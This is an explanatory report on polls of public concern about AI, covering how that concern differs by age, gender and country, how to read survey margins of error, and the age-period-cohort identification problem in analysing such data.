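# What drives public concern about AI risk across age groups

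## What could explain who worries about AI?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people report in polls. It is widespread, and it has grown in the United States. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. McClain and Park work at Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that supplies much of the American evidence.

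Researchers once had a fairly clear idea of who worries about AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarizes earlier surveys as finding more apprehension among older people, people with less formal education and political conservatives. The age pattern, at least, fits the common view that the people who use a new technology least also trust it least.

The American data no longer fit this explanation very well. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, against 35% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Yet adults under 30 use chatbots at least as much as any other age group, and nearly three times as much as the oldest. In a Fox News poll, too, more voters under 30 thought AI hurts than thought it helps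 in every area listed, including American competitiveness with other countries, where voters as a whole leaned slightly towards "helps".

Adults under 30 in Pew's survey were more likely than those 65 and over to expect harm from AI, but part of that gap exists because older adults were more often unsure (21% of the older group, against 8% of the younger). The two groups were about equally likely to expect a positive effect, at 15% and 14%. Among those who gave a forecast, roughly 44% of the older group and 52% of the younger group expected harm, which narrows the gap from 13 points to about 8.

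### Four things that pollsters call concern

A feeling of worry, a forecast of harm, a numerical probability and a priority for government are different things, and it helps to separate them before asking why people worry. News reports tend to conflate them, and academic work sometimes does too. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things. For example, someone can accept AI, in the sense of being willing to use it, and still have a low opinion of it.

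Concern, in the strict sense, is the worry that a respondent states. Pew's long-running question measures it relative to excitement, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes respondents feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). A mildly uneasy person with no enthusiasm gives the same answer as a frightened one, and a person with strong hopes and strong fears chooses "equally both". Other surveys measure the strength of concern directly. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI development, on a scale from one ("not at all concerned") to seven ("extremely concerned"). It asked separately whether they supported further development, whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and what effect AI would have on things like jobs and healthcare.

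Expecting AI to cause harm is different from worrying about it. In June 2026, 71% of American adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, according to McClain and Park. A retired engineer might believe this without worrying about it. The 48% in the puzzle above is also a forecast, so it does not by itself show that young people feel more worried than older people do.

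*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That figure is the share of voters who held this view, not the probability they assigned to extinction. A voter who put the probability at 5% would presumably answer "unlikely" but could still be very worried, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is a large risk by any ordinary standard. This may be part of the reason why far more people report worry than expect extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though the two polls are worded differently, so the exact size of the gap between them is not very informative. Asking people for a probability can also affect their answers, because replies can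 change with the format requested, such as a percentage or odds of one in some number.

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. That is around one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the share among voters in general. These figures are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that believing AI will probably kill everyone has almost no bearing on whether a voter treats it as a leading political issue, which is odd if the forecast is taken at face value. Gizmodo reports a similar result from another poll, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance, although it had risen more than the others.

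Some of this comes from the question format. When people are asked about priorities, AI competes with everything else on their minds, so they can rank it low and still worry about it a good deal. When AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked Americans to name in their own words up to five issues for the government to work on in 2026, about seven in ten mentioned an economic issue.

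### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is age or year of birth. An age effect is a difference due to how old people are or their stage of life, whenever they were born. For example, perhaps people at the start of a career have more to lose from automation. Under an age effect, today's worried 25-year-olds would be less worried by 50, and the next 25-year-olds would be worried in their place. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born in different years, so the worry would stay with them as they aged. Growing up with social media, for instance, might have left one generation suspicious of technology companies. Neither effect can produce a rapid swing among adults under 30, because that group spans twelve years of age and only about a twelfth of it turns over each year. A rapid swing suggests a period effect, which is a change that reaches all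 ages at about the same time, or an event that affected the young in particular.

Familiarity is the explanation behind the older view of who worries about AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers 64 studies on AI built for particular tasks, lists it with trust and privacy among the key factors in how people see the risks. The idea is usually that people worry less about AI once they use it and find it ordinary. Heavy chatbot users should then worry less than non-users, and a country's worry should fall as use spreads. The findings on young Americans contradict this version of the idea.

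Familiarity with AI could still explain who worries about it if contact sometimes increases worry. A student who uses a chatbot every day, for example, may notice how well it does the work the student hoped to be paid for. That seems plausible, but an explanation that allows contact to either raise or lower worry fits any result, so it explains nothing unless its defenders specify in advance which kinds of contact should have which effect. Having heard of AI, feeling knowledgeable about it and using it are different kinds of familiarity, and may well affect worry differently.

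The dread explanation comes from the psychometric paradigm, a research method that explains perceived risk by how people rate a hazard's qualities. Ratings of how catastrophic, fatal or uncontrollable a hazard seems tend to go together, and psychologists call this dimension dread. Ratings of how new, unobservable and poorly understood it seems form a second dimension, called unknown risk. If dread drives worry about AI, then a 22-year-old and a 70-year-old who find AI equally catastrophic and uncontrollable should be about equally worried, and any gap between age groups should reflect a gap in those ratings. A vivid incident could raise worry sharply even if it didn't change the actual odds of disaster, while reassuring statistics should do little to reduce it.

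Informed reasoning is judgment that responds to relevant evidence about AI. If it explains people's worry, the key prediction is that someone who grows more worried after reading about a failed safety test should grow less worried after reading about a successful one. Worry can reasonably depend on what a person stands to lose, so a young worker may worry more than a pensioner without either being mistaken. But a forecast about society as a whole should not depend on the forecaster's own stakes. If young and old people disagree about what AI will do to the country, they have seen different evidence, they count different things as harm, or at least one group is reasoning badly.

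| Explanation | Differences between age groups | Change over time | Response to new information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age or birth cohort | Steady gaps that follow stage of life or year of birth | None from an age effect, slow change from a cohort effect | Little |
| Familiarity, if contact reassures | The groups with most contact worry least | Worry falls as contact spreads | First-hand experience matters more than facts about risk |
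| Dread | Gaps match differences in how catastrophic or uncontrollable AI seems | Sudden rises after vivid events | Statistics matter little, signs of control or its loss matter a lot |
| Informed reasoning | Gaps appear where evidence or personal stakes differ | Worry rises and falls with the evidence | People move in the direction of the evidence |

These explanations can all be true at once. Age and familiarity are hard to separate, since comparing chatbot users with non-users partly means comparing younger people with older ones. Biały and colleagues add that the effects of age, gender and education on attitudes to AI depend on social context and the kind of AI. An explanation that holds for hiring software might not hold for medical diagnosis.

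Dread is the hardest cause to place because the other causes may work through it. Suppose a woman reads that engineers cannot reliably control the systems they build, judges the report sound, and comes to see AI as uncontrollable. Her dread rating goes up, and so does her worry. A survey would show a strong link between dread and worry, and a careless analyst might conclude that emotion caused the worry, when the process began with reasoning. Familiarity could also work through dread, if daily use makes AI seem less strange and less uncontrollable. The usual statistical remedy, comparing people who have the same dread rating, makes the problem worse because it removes the part of reasoning's or familiarity's influence that passes through dread, so both look weaker than they are.

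Experiments are a better way to separate the explanations, because a researcher who gives information to a random half of respondents knows what came first. But experiments are scarce, making up 12.4% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys. The *Systematic literature review* on narrow AI reports that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how perceptions of AI risk form.

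### How to read a survey percentage

Much of the evidence consists of survey percentages, often broken down by age, and these are less exact than they look. A good poll starts from a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodology* that Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it selects the adult who has the next birthday. Of the panel members Pew invited to the February 2026 survey, 87% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% after accounting for the majority who never join the panel and those who leave it.

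Weighting partly corrects for differences between the people who answer a poll and the population. If young men make up a smaller share of the respondents than of the country, each young man's answers count for more. Pew weights by age, gender, education, race, party, frequency of internet use and several other traits, but it cannot weight by a trait it does not measure. If people who distrust technology turn down surveys more often than others with the same age, education and internet use, the poll will understate worry, and readers will not be able to tell from the published figures.

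What the published margin of error does cover is the luck of the draw. At the customary 95% level of confidence, it is

$$M = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of people interviewed. For 1,000 interviews and an even split, this comes to 3.1 percentage points. Weighting widens it, because an uneven count of answers carries less information than an even one. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, gives the example of a poll whose weighting leaves 1,000 interviews worth only 667, with a margin of 3.8 points. The calculation requires a probability sample, and it takes no account of error from the wording of the question.

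A subgroup has a larger margin of error than the whole sample because it has fewer respondents. For its February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 1.6 points for all 5,119 respondents, 3.0 points for the 1,290 aged 65 and over, and 4.3 points for the 723 under 30. The survey is thus least precise for the youngest adults, the age group of most interest here. Pew Research Center warns elsewhere that the margin can reach 10 points or more with only 100 or so interviews.

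Comparing two groups adds their errors together, though not by plain addition. Lancaster University gives the standard formula for two independent samples, which in terms of margins becomes

$$M_{\text{difference}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} \approx \sqrt{M_1^2+M_2^2}$$

The share expecting AI to harm society was 48% among adults under 30 and 35% among those 65 and over, a difference of 13 points. The margin of error for that difference is √(4.3² + 3.0²), or about 5.2 points, so the true gap is probably between 8 and 18 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 3-point difference between people aged 50 to 64 (38%) and those 65 and over has a margin of about 4.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

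The same formula applies to changes within one group over time. If two surveys each measure adults under 30 to within 4.3 points, the change between them has a margin of about 6 points. Pew's June 2026 survey was smaller than its February one, with 3,488 respondents according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), so its margins by age are probably wider. A rise of 3 or 4 points among the young from one year to the next is weak evidence of a real change, but a rise that continues over several surveys is much harder to attribute to chance.

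## How much does concern about AI differ by age?

In 2021, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose with age. That pattern has since broken down, according to yearly results from Pew's long-running question (McClain and Park). The table shows the percentage of each age group who said they were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
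| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

The gap in concern between the oldest and youngest adults grew from 12 points in 2021 to 20 in 2024, then shrank to 4 in 2026. It grew at first because concern rose more among older people, by 18 points in both age groups over 50 between 2021 and 2023, compared with 11 points among adults under 30. The gap has narrowed since 2024 because concern among adults under 30 has risen by 16 points, while the figure for people 65 and over was 59% in both 2024 and 2026.

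Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen in every survey since 2023, from 59% to 47%. This helps explain why the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% in that time, even though concern among the young rose by 13 points. In 2026, people aged 50 to 64 are the least concerned and people 65 and over are the most, so the largest gap is between adjacent age groups. None of the usual explanations obviously predicts a drop only among people aged 50 to 64.

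Excitement has fallen too. In 2021, 25% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned, and now 11% are. Among people 65 and over, the share fell from 11% to 4%. Young adults are now nearly as concerned as the oldest group, but slightly more of them are excited. Subtracting the excited share from the concerned share gives 44 points for adults under 30 and 55 for those 65 and over, a gap of 11 points, down from 35 in 2024.

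### Which changes are larger than sampling error?

The June 2026 survey included only 569 adults under 30. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) uses the same survey and gives margins of error of 4.7 points for that group, 3.1 for ages 30 to 49, 3.5 for ages 50 to 64 and 3.9 for ages 65 and over. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the matching margins for June 2025 as 4.2, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.1 points. Combining the two years' margins with the formula for the difference between two samples gives the following.

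| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30, change from 2025 to 2026 | +8 | 6.3 |
| 30–49, change from 2025 to 2026 | +3 | 4.0 |
| 50–64, change from 2025 to 2026 | −5 | 4.7 |
| 65 and over, change from 2025 to 2026 | +3 | 5.0 |
| 65 and over minus under 30, in 2025 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 65 and over minus under 30, in 2026 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 65 and over minus 50–64, in 2026 | 12 | 5.2 |
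| Under 30 minus 50–64, in 2026 | 8 | 5.9 |

The rise among young people is larger than its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop among people aged 50 to 64 only just exceeds its margin, and since Pew publishes whole percentages, rounding alone could account for the excess. A single drop of this size would be weak evidence, but this is the third in a row.

The 4-point gap in 2026 is smaller than its margin of error. The oldest adults could be anywhere from 10 points more concerned than the youngest to 2 points less concerned, so it is too early to say that the gap has closed. The narrowing from 9 points to 4 over the past year could also be due to chance, because a change in a gap combines the errors of four estimates and has a margin of about 8 points. The 16-point narrowing since 2024 is much less likely to be due to chance. If the 2024 margins were similar, it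 is about twice what chance would plausibly produce.

Pew draws its respondents from one standing panel, so some people probably answered in both years. These calculations treat each year's respondents as an independent sample, so the estimates of the yearly changes should be a little more precise than the table suggests.

### Other questions give a different order

Another yearly survey, by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, shows a similar but larger shift. It asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who chose "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 were therefore 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points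 above it in 2026.

The national figure includes adults under 30, so comparing them with it understates how far they have moved relative to everyone else. They make up roughly a fifth of American adults, which implies that about 42% of people aged 30 and over chose "more harm" in 2023 and about 37% in 2026. The share of adults under 30 choosing that answer therefore went from about 12 points below the older group's to about 10 points above it. Pew and Gallup asked different questions of different people, and both found a steep rise among the young after 2024, so a fluke in one survey is not a good explanation.

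Gallup's results also make the falling concern among Pew's 50-to-64 group harder to explain. The share of people aged 45 to 59 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by nine points in the past year, which makes it less likely that concern fell because established workers have come to feel safe.

The age differences nearly disappear in the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, which had separate questions about concern and excitement. The poll groups people by generation, and its Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) corresponds closely to Pew's adults under 30. The last column is recalculated to exclude people who gave no opinion. All figures are percentages.

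| Generation (born) | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Expect more harm than good in daily life | No opinion on harm | Expect more harm, among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation Z (1997–2008) | 35 | 35 | 55 | 9 | 60 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 39 | 41 | 52 | 8 | 57 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 36 | 36 | 57 | 11 | 63 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 39 | 34 | 58 | 10 | 64 |
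| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 31 | 20 | 48 | 30 | 69 |

Between 31% and 39% of each generation were very concerned, with no steady trend from young to old. Most of this variation may be sampling error. The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points for all 1,397 respondents, but it would be about 7 points for a generation making up a fifth of them. The Silent Generation, now over 80, is much smaller, and its margin would be about 10 points if the poll reached 150 of its members.

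Pew's question would probably rank these age groups differently, because it counts people who are mildly uneasy and unenthusiastic as concerned. Members of the Silent Generation were the least likely to be very concerned but also by far the least likely to be excited, so Pew's wording may exaggerate how worried older people are. For the same reason, some of the recent rise in concern among young people could come from lost enthusiasm, without any increase in fear.

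The age gap also seems to depend on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Quinnipiac offered only "more good" or "more harm", and 55% of Generation Z chose harm, the same as among all adults. Gallup also offered "equal amounts", and the share of young people choosing harm was 8 points above the national figure. Perhaps older people who lean towards harm are more likely than young people to choose a middle answer when they can. The comparison is loose, though, because Gallup asked about AI's overall effects on society and Quinnipiac asked about daily life.

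Differences between age groups can be much larger depending on the subject of the question. When Quinnipiac asked about the military using AI to select targets, 69% of Generation Z were opposed, compared with 32% of the Silent Generation. Age groups barely differ on the speed of AI development. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

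### What to do with people who are not sure

Older people are much more likely to say they don't know what AI will do, and excluding those answers can change how the age groups rank. The Silent Generation is the least likely of all generations to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, but becomes the most likely when only people with an opinion are counted. For education, the same change narrows the gap between Generation Z and the Silent Generation from 21 points to about 4.

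There is a simple way to see how much uncertainty this creates. Suppose that a share *h* of a group expects harm and a share *u* is unsure. If the unsure had to choose, the share expecting harm would be somewhere between *h* and *h* + *u*. If they would answer in the same proportions as everyone else in their group, it would be

$$\frac{h}{1-u}$$

For Pew's February 2026 question about AI's effect on society, the range is 48% to 56% among adults under 30 (8% were unsure) and 35% to 56% among people 65 and over (21% were unsure). Because these ranges overlap, the two groups could in principle hold the same view.

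If unsure adults under 30 split like the rest of their age group, 52% of that group would expect harm. For the oldest group to match that, about 80% of its unsure members would have to expect harm, compared with 44% of those who answered, which is unlikely. Young adults therefore do seem more pessimistic about society, by about 8 points when the unsure are excluded. But the apparent decline with age disappears, because the recalculated share is 43% or 44% in each of the three older groups. The remaining difference is between adults under 30 and everyone else.

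Even that difference is doubtful when people are asked how AI will affect them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 37% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 28% of people 65 and over. But 29% of the older group were unsure, compared with 12% of the younger group. Excluding people who were unsure, the figures are 42% and 39%, a difference well within sampling error. For the two groups to agree exactly, only about half of the unsure older people would need to expect a negative effect.

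Excluding people who answer "not sure" can discard real opinions. A retired woman may give that answer because she has never thought about AI, or because she has thought about it and concluded that nobody can know what it will do over 20 years. The 13-point gap on society is the right figure for comparing how many people in each group predict harm, but the 8-point gap, which excludes the unsure, is a better guide to which way each group leans.

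The way a poll offers a "don't know" answer affects how many people choose it. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests, 39% of Generation Z and 76% of the Silent Generation chose the option "don't you know enough about it to say". Many older people were also unsure about a narrower subject, whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Kikuchi and colleagues found that at least four in ten people aged 65 and over were unsure about each use. Among adults under 30, 49% thought chatbots hurt people using them for loneliness more than they helped.

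Questions about feelings get few "not sure" answers, presumably because people know how they feel even when they can't forecast anything. When Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, 1% to 5% of each generation had no answer. In Pew's June 2025 survey, about 1% of Americans didn't answer the question about concern and excitement, so "not sure" answers don't explain why the age gap on that question narrowed.

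### The gender gap

Women are more worried than men, and the difference is more consistent than the one between age groups. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. That 12-point gap is wider than the 8 points separating the most and least concerned generations, and easier to trust, because each sex makes up about half of the sample. On that assumption the margin for the gap is between 6 and 7 points. (Party divides Americans more than either, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned.)

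Women were also more likely than men to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life (61% against 49%), in education (69% against 59%) and in health care (53% against 36%). Unlike the age differences, these gaps don't depend on whether people without an opinion are counted. Excluding them widens the gap on daily life from 12 points to about 16.

Quinnipiac found that 40% of men and 31% of women were at least somewhat excited about AI, so women are both more worried and less excited than men. The oldest Americans differ from other generations mainly in being less excited, which is a reason to doubt that the sex and age gaps have the same cause.

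Men and women don't differ on every question about AI. Kikuchi and colleagues found little or no difference between them on whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Still, sex now predicts whether an American is very concerned about AI better than age does, although Pew found a 20-point age gap in 2024.

### Does the American pattern hold elsewhere?

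In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries about their concern and excitement over AI. Poushter and colleagues chart 19 countries, including the United States, where people aged 50 and over were significantly more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned, though their text counts 18. They chart none where the younger group was more concerned. The survey found no significant difference between the two groups in the other six countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey).

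| Country | 18–34, mainly concerned (%) | 50 and over, mainly concerned (%) | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 18 | 59 | 41 |
| Brazil | 32 | 60 | 28 |
| Japan | 14 | 38 | 24 |
| France | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| Australia | 42 | 57 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 46 | 15 |
| Germany | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| South Africa | 26 | 35 | 9 |
| United States | 47 | 54 | 7 |

The American age gap was the smallest of the 19 countries, where the median gap was 17 points. The United States stood out for its young adults, a larger share of whom were concerned than in any other country on the chart. Older Americans were about as concerned as older Australians and less concerned than older Greeks or Brazilians.

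The United States may have diverged from other countries only recently. Pew's American figures for 2024, regrouped into roughly the same age bands as its international survey, give an age gap of about 16 points, close to the median of the 19 countries a year later. The American gap was therefore probably fairly typical until young adults' views changed. Pew finished the international survey before the 8-point rise among young Americans between June 2025 and June 2026, so it can't show whether young people elsewhere have since changed their views too.

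Missing answers don't explain the gaps abroad. In ten of the countries, including Greece, Brazil and France, older people were less likely than younger ones to answer. People who don't answer aren't counted as concerned, so the missing answers lower the older group's figure and make the gap look smaller than it is among people who answered.

The gender gap also appears outside the United States, though not everywhere. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. This 15-point gap is the same size as the British age gap.

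The age pattern looks different when people are asked about both nervousness and excitement. In March and April 2026, the research company Ipsos asked 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous and, separately, whether they made them excited. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that people under 35 were both the most nervous age group, at 52%, and the most excited, at 56%. The averages for all adults were 50% and 51%.

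The Ipsos results are consistent with Pew's. Young people who are both nervous and excited raise both Ipsos figures, but many of them would presumably tell Pew that they feel both equally, so Pew would not count them as "more concerned". Young people's nervousness is also only 2 points above the average. Together, the surveys suggest that young people in much of the world are about as nervous as older people and more excited, and that young Americans are unusual in having lost much of their excitement.

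Poushter and colleagues found that older people were more concerned about AI in general than younger people in all nine European Union countries they surveyed, by between 12 and 41 points. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) nevertheless describes Europe as "the same" picture as the United States. It cites a European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026, which found fear of losing jobs to AI highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. But a person can fear for jobs while feeling positive about AI in general. Poushter and colleagues' results are a year older than the Commission's, so European opinion may have shifted since, but a survey about jobs can't establish that it has.

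Age was not a strong predictor of attitudes across countries before chatbots became popular, either. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from December 2019 to March 2020. They found that age, sex, education, religiousness, trust in institutions and several views about science were all associated with whether people thought AI was good or bad for society, but only weakly. Together, all the factors studied, including where people lived, accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in opinion. A weak association across 20 economies does not rule out a strong one in a few of them, and the 41-point gap in Greece shows that age differences within a country can be large. Rice and Wu also left out the 14.2% of people who answered "both", "neither" or "don't know", or who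 refused to answer, so their results describe only people who called AI good or bad.

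## Is the difference due to age, birth cohort or the times?

Young Americans may have become more worried about AI because of their stage of life (an age effect), when they were born (a cohort effect) or recent events (a period effect). The cause affects how long their worry is likely to last.

### Why the data can't separate the three

No two survey answers can differ only in the person's age, only in their year of birth or only in the survey year. Leaving aside whether someone has had a birthday yet that year, survey year always equals age plus year of birth, so any two of them determine the third. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old in the same survey also differ in year of birth. The 25-year-olds of 2021 and those of 2026 are the same age, but they were born in different years and answered at different times. A woman who answers in both years has the same year of birth each time, but by 2026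 she is five years older and the world has changed around her.

Sociologists call this the identification problem. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, found little agreement on how to deal with it, despite hundreds and perhaps thousands of articles. To see why it is so stubborn, suppose that worry *Y* depends on age *A*, survey year *P* (for period) and year of birth *C* (for cohort), each with a constant slope:

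$$Y = \mu + \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C$$

Because *A* − *P* + *C* is always zero, adding any multiple *v* of it changes nothing:

$$Y = \mu + (\alpha + v)A + (\pi - v)P + (\gamma + v)C$$

An analyst can therefore add any number to both the age and cohort slopes, subtract it from the period slope, and get exactly the same predictions. In an imaginary country, 40% of 30-year-olds and 50% of 50-year-olds were worried about AI in 2020, and the figures for those ages in 2030 are 45% and 55%. All three explanations in this table (slopes in percentage points) fit those four numbers perfectly.

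| Explanation | Per year of age | Per calendar year | Per year of later birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ageing and the times both raise worry | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The times raise worry, but people born later worry less | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Ageing raises worry, and people born later worry more | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

For example, suppose 50-year-olds in 2030 are 15 points more worried about AI risk than 30-year-olds were in 2020. They are 20 years older, answered 10 years later and were born 10 years earlier. Ageing could add 10 points and the times 5. If people born later worry less, the times could add 10 points and the earlier birth 5. If people born later worry more, ageing could add 20 points and the earlier birth subtract 5.

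The data do determine certain sums, because *v* cancels out of them. Under every explanation, worry among people born in the same year rises by α + π, or 1 point a year, and worry at any given age rises by γ + π, or half a point a year. The explanations also give the same forecast, as long as all the trends continue.

The age and cohort explanations imply different futures if a trend stops. Suppose the times stop making people more worried after 2030. If ageing also raises worry, individuals will keep becoming more worried as they get older, while the figure for 30-year-olds stays the same. If people born later worry less, individuals will stop changing, and the country will slowly become less worried as new generations replace old ones. A larger survey wouldn't help to choose between these futures, and Fosse and Winship (2019) stress in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that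 the problem would remain even with an infinite sample.

This problem affects only steady trends, so analysts can still identify bends, jumps and humps from the data. If worry in the imaginary country had jumped by 10 points at every age in 2025 and then returned to its old path, no combination of steady slopes could have produced the jump, and an analyst could safely attribute it to something that happened that year.

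### Ways around the problem

According to Fosse and Winship, the most common response by far is to leave out one of the three variables. This assumes that the variable has no effect at all, a strong assumption that researchers often don't mention. The assumption is partly testable, because the data would reveal any bends or jumps in the missing variable's effect.

Leaving out year of birth is hard to justify if the demographer Norman Ryder was right. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985, a reprint of a 1965 article), Ryder described how a society renews itself as new birth cohorts arrive and old ones die, which he called "demographic metabolism". Cohorts differ because schools teach them different things, their members influence one another, and they live through different events. A society can therefore change a great deal without any individual changing their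 mind. Ryder also thought that young adults were prominent in technological change, so AI is a natural place to look for cohort effects.

A more modest assumption is that two neighbouring groups are the same. Tuberculosis researchers, for instance, have assumed that ages 5 to 9 and ages 10 to 14 have the same effect on the disease. Even this fixes all three slopes at once. In the imaginary country, assuming that 30- and 50-year-olds are equally worried, other things being equal, makes the age slope zero, so the times must raise worry and people born later must worry less. Making the same assumption about two neighbouring birth cohorts instead gives a different answer that fits just as well. Rodgers, a critic quoted by Fosse and Winship, called such a constraint "exquisitely precise" because a small error in it can change the estimates greatly.

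The intrinsic estimator is an attempt to avoid choosing among solutions that fit equally well. It picks the one whose squared estimates have the smallest sum. In the imaginary country, this rule selects the explanation in which ageing and the times each add half a point and year of birth adds nothing. But if we measure age in decades and leave the other two in years, the same rule applied to the same data gives an age slope of almost zero, a period slope of almost 1 and a cohort slope of almost −0.5.

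This is a simplified version of the estimator, but the real one has a similar weakness. Te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends* that the estimator's results depend heavily on how the analyst codes the categories. They also argued that anyone who uses it needs a theoretical reason to expect small estimates. Its defenders reply that it has good statistical properties and that they don't claim it recovers the true slopes. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but most readers of such a study want to know the true slopes.

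Hierarchical models, another popular option, treat the effects of survey year and birth cohort as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, which lets software estimate the effects of age, survey year and cohort together. Luo and Hodges (2019) proved in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* that this only hides the assumption needed to separate them. A model that treats one effect as random forces that effect's steady trend to zero. If it treats two as random, the hidden constraint depends on how much their true effects bend away from a straight line.

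Luo and Hodges also tried six versions of the model on the same 54,674 respondents from American survey data covering 1974 to 2014. In the versions that treated birth cohort as a random effect, happiness rose until about age 30, levelled off and rose again after about 55, and cohorts hardly differed. In the other versions, happiness rose and then fell with age, and younger cohorts were less happy.

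Fosse and Winship found that hierarchical models usually set the steady cohort trend close to zero. A researcher who fitted one to surveys about AI would therefore probably find little steady trend across birth years, even if there was one. Bayesian methods that pull estimates towards simple patterns are also biased, as *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows using simulated data. Researchers still use hierarchical models. *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits* (2026) applies the approach to the personality scores of 773,714 people and reports marked differences between generations on many traits, but describes the method as only "partially addressing" the identification problem.

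Fosse and Winship prefer to give up on exact answers and work out a range. If θ₁ stands for α + π and θ₂ for γ + π, both of which the data reveal, then any limits on the period slope also limit the other two:

$$\theta_1 - \pi_{\max} \le \alpha \le \theta_1 - \pi_{\min}, \qquad \theta_2 - \pi_{\max} \le \gamma \le \theta_2 - \pi_{\min}$$

In the imaginary country, θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is 0.5. If we assume that neither ageing nor the times make people less worried, the age and period slopes must each lie between 0 and 1. The cohort slope must then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so we can't tell whether people born later worry more or less. If we also assume that people born later don't worry less, the period slope can be at most 0.5 and the age slope must be at least 0.5, so ageing increases worry. Anyone who doubts this conclusion can see which assumptions to dispute. This is an advantage over the intrinsic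 estimator and the hierarchical models.

Another option is to measure the causes directly. Age and year of birth affect worry about AI only through things like job prospects, schooling and experience with technology. If researchers could measure everything through which age affects worry, they could use those measurements to account for age, then estimate the effects of birth cohort and the times normally. But it is hard to be sure they have measured everything.

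### What following the same people can settle

Interviewing the same people repeatedly doesn't separate the effects of age from those of the times, because everyone in the study gets older as the calendar advances. If a researcher follows people born in 1990 and they become more worried between 30 and 40, the change is α + π, the sum of the age and period slopes. Fosse and Winship point out that the researcher can't separate the two slopes using that study alone.

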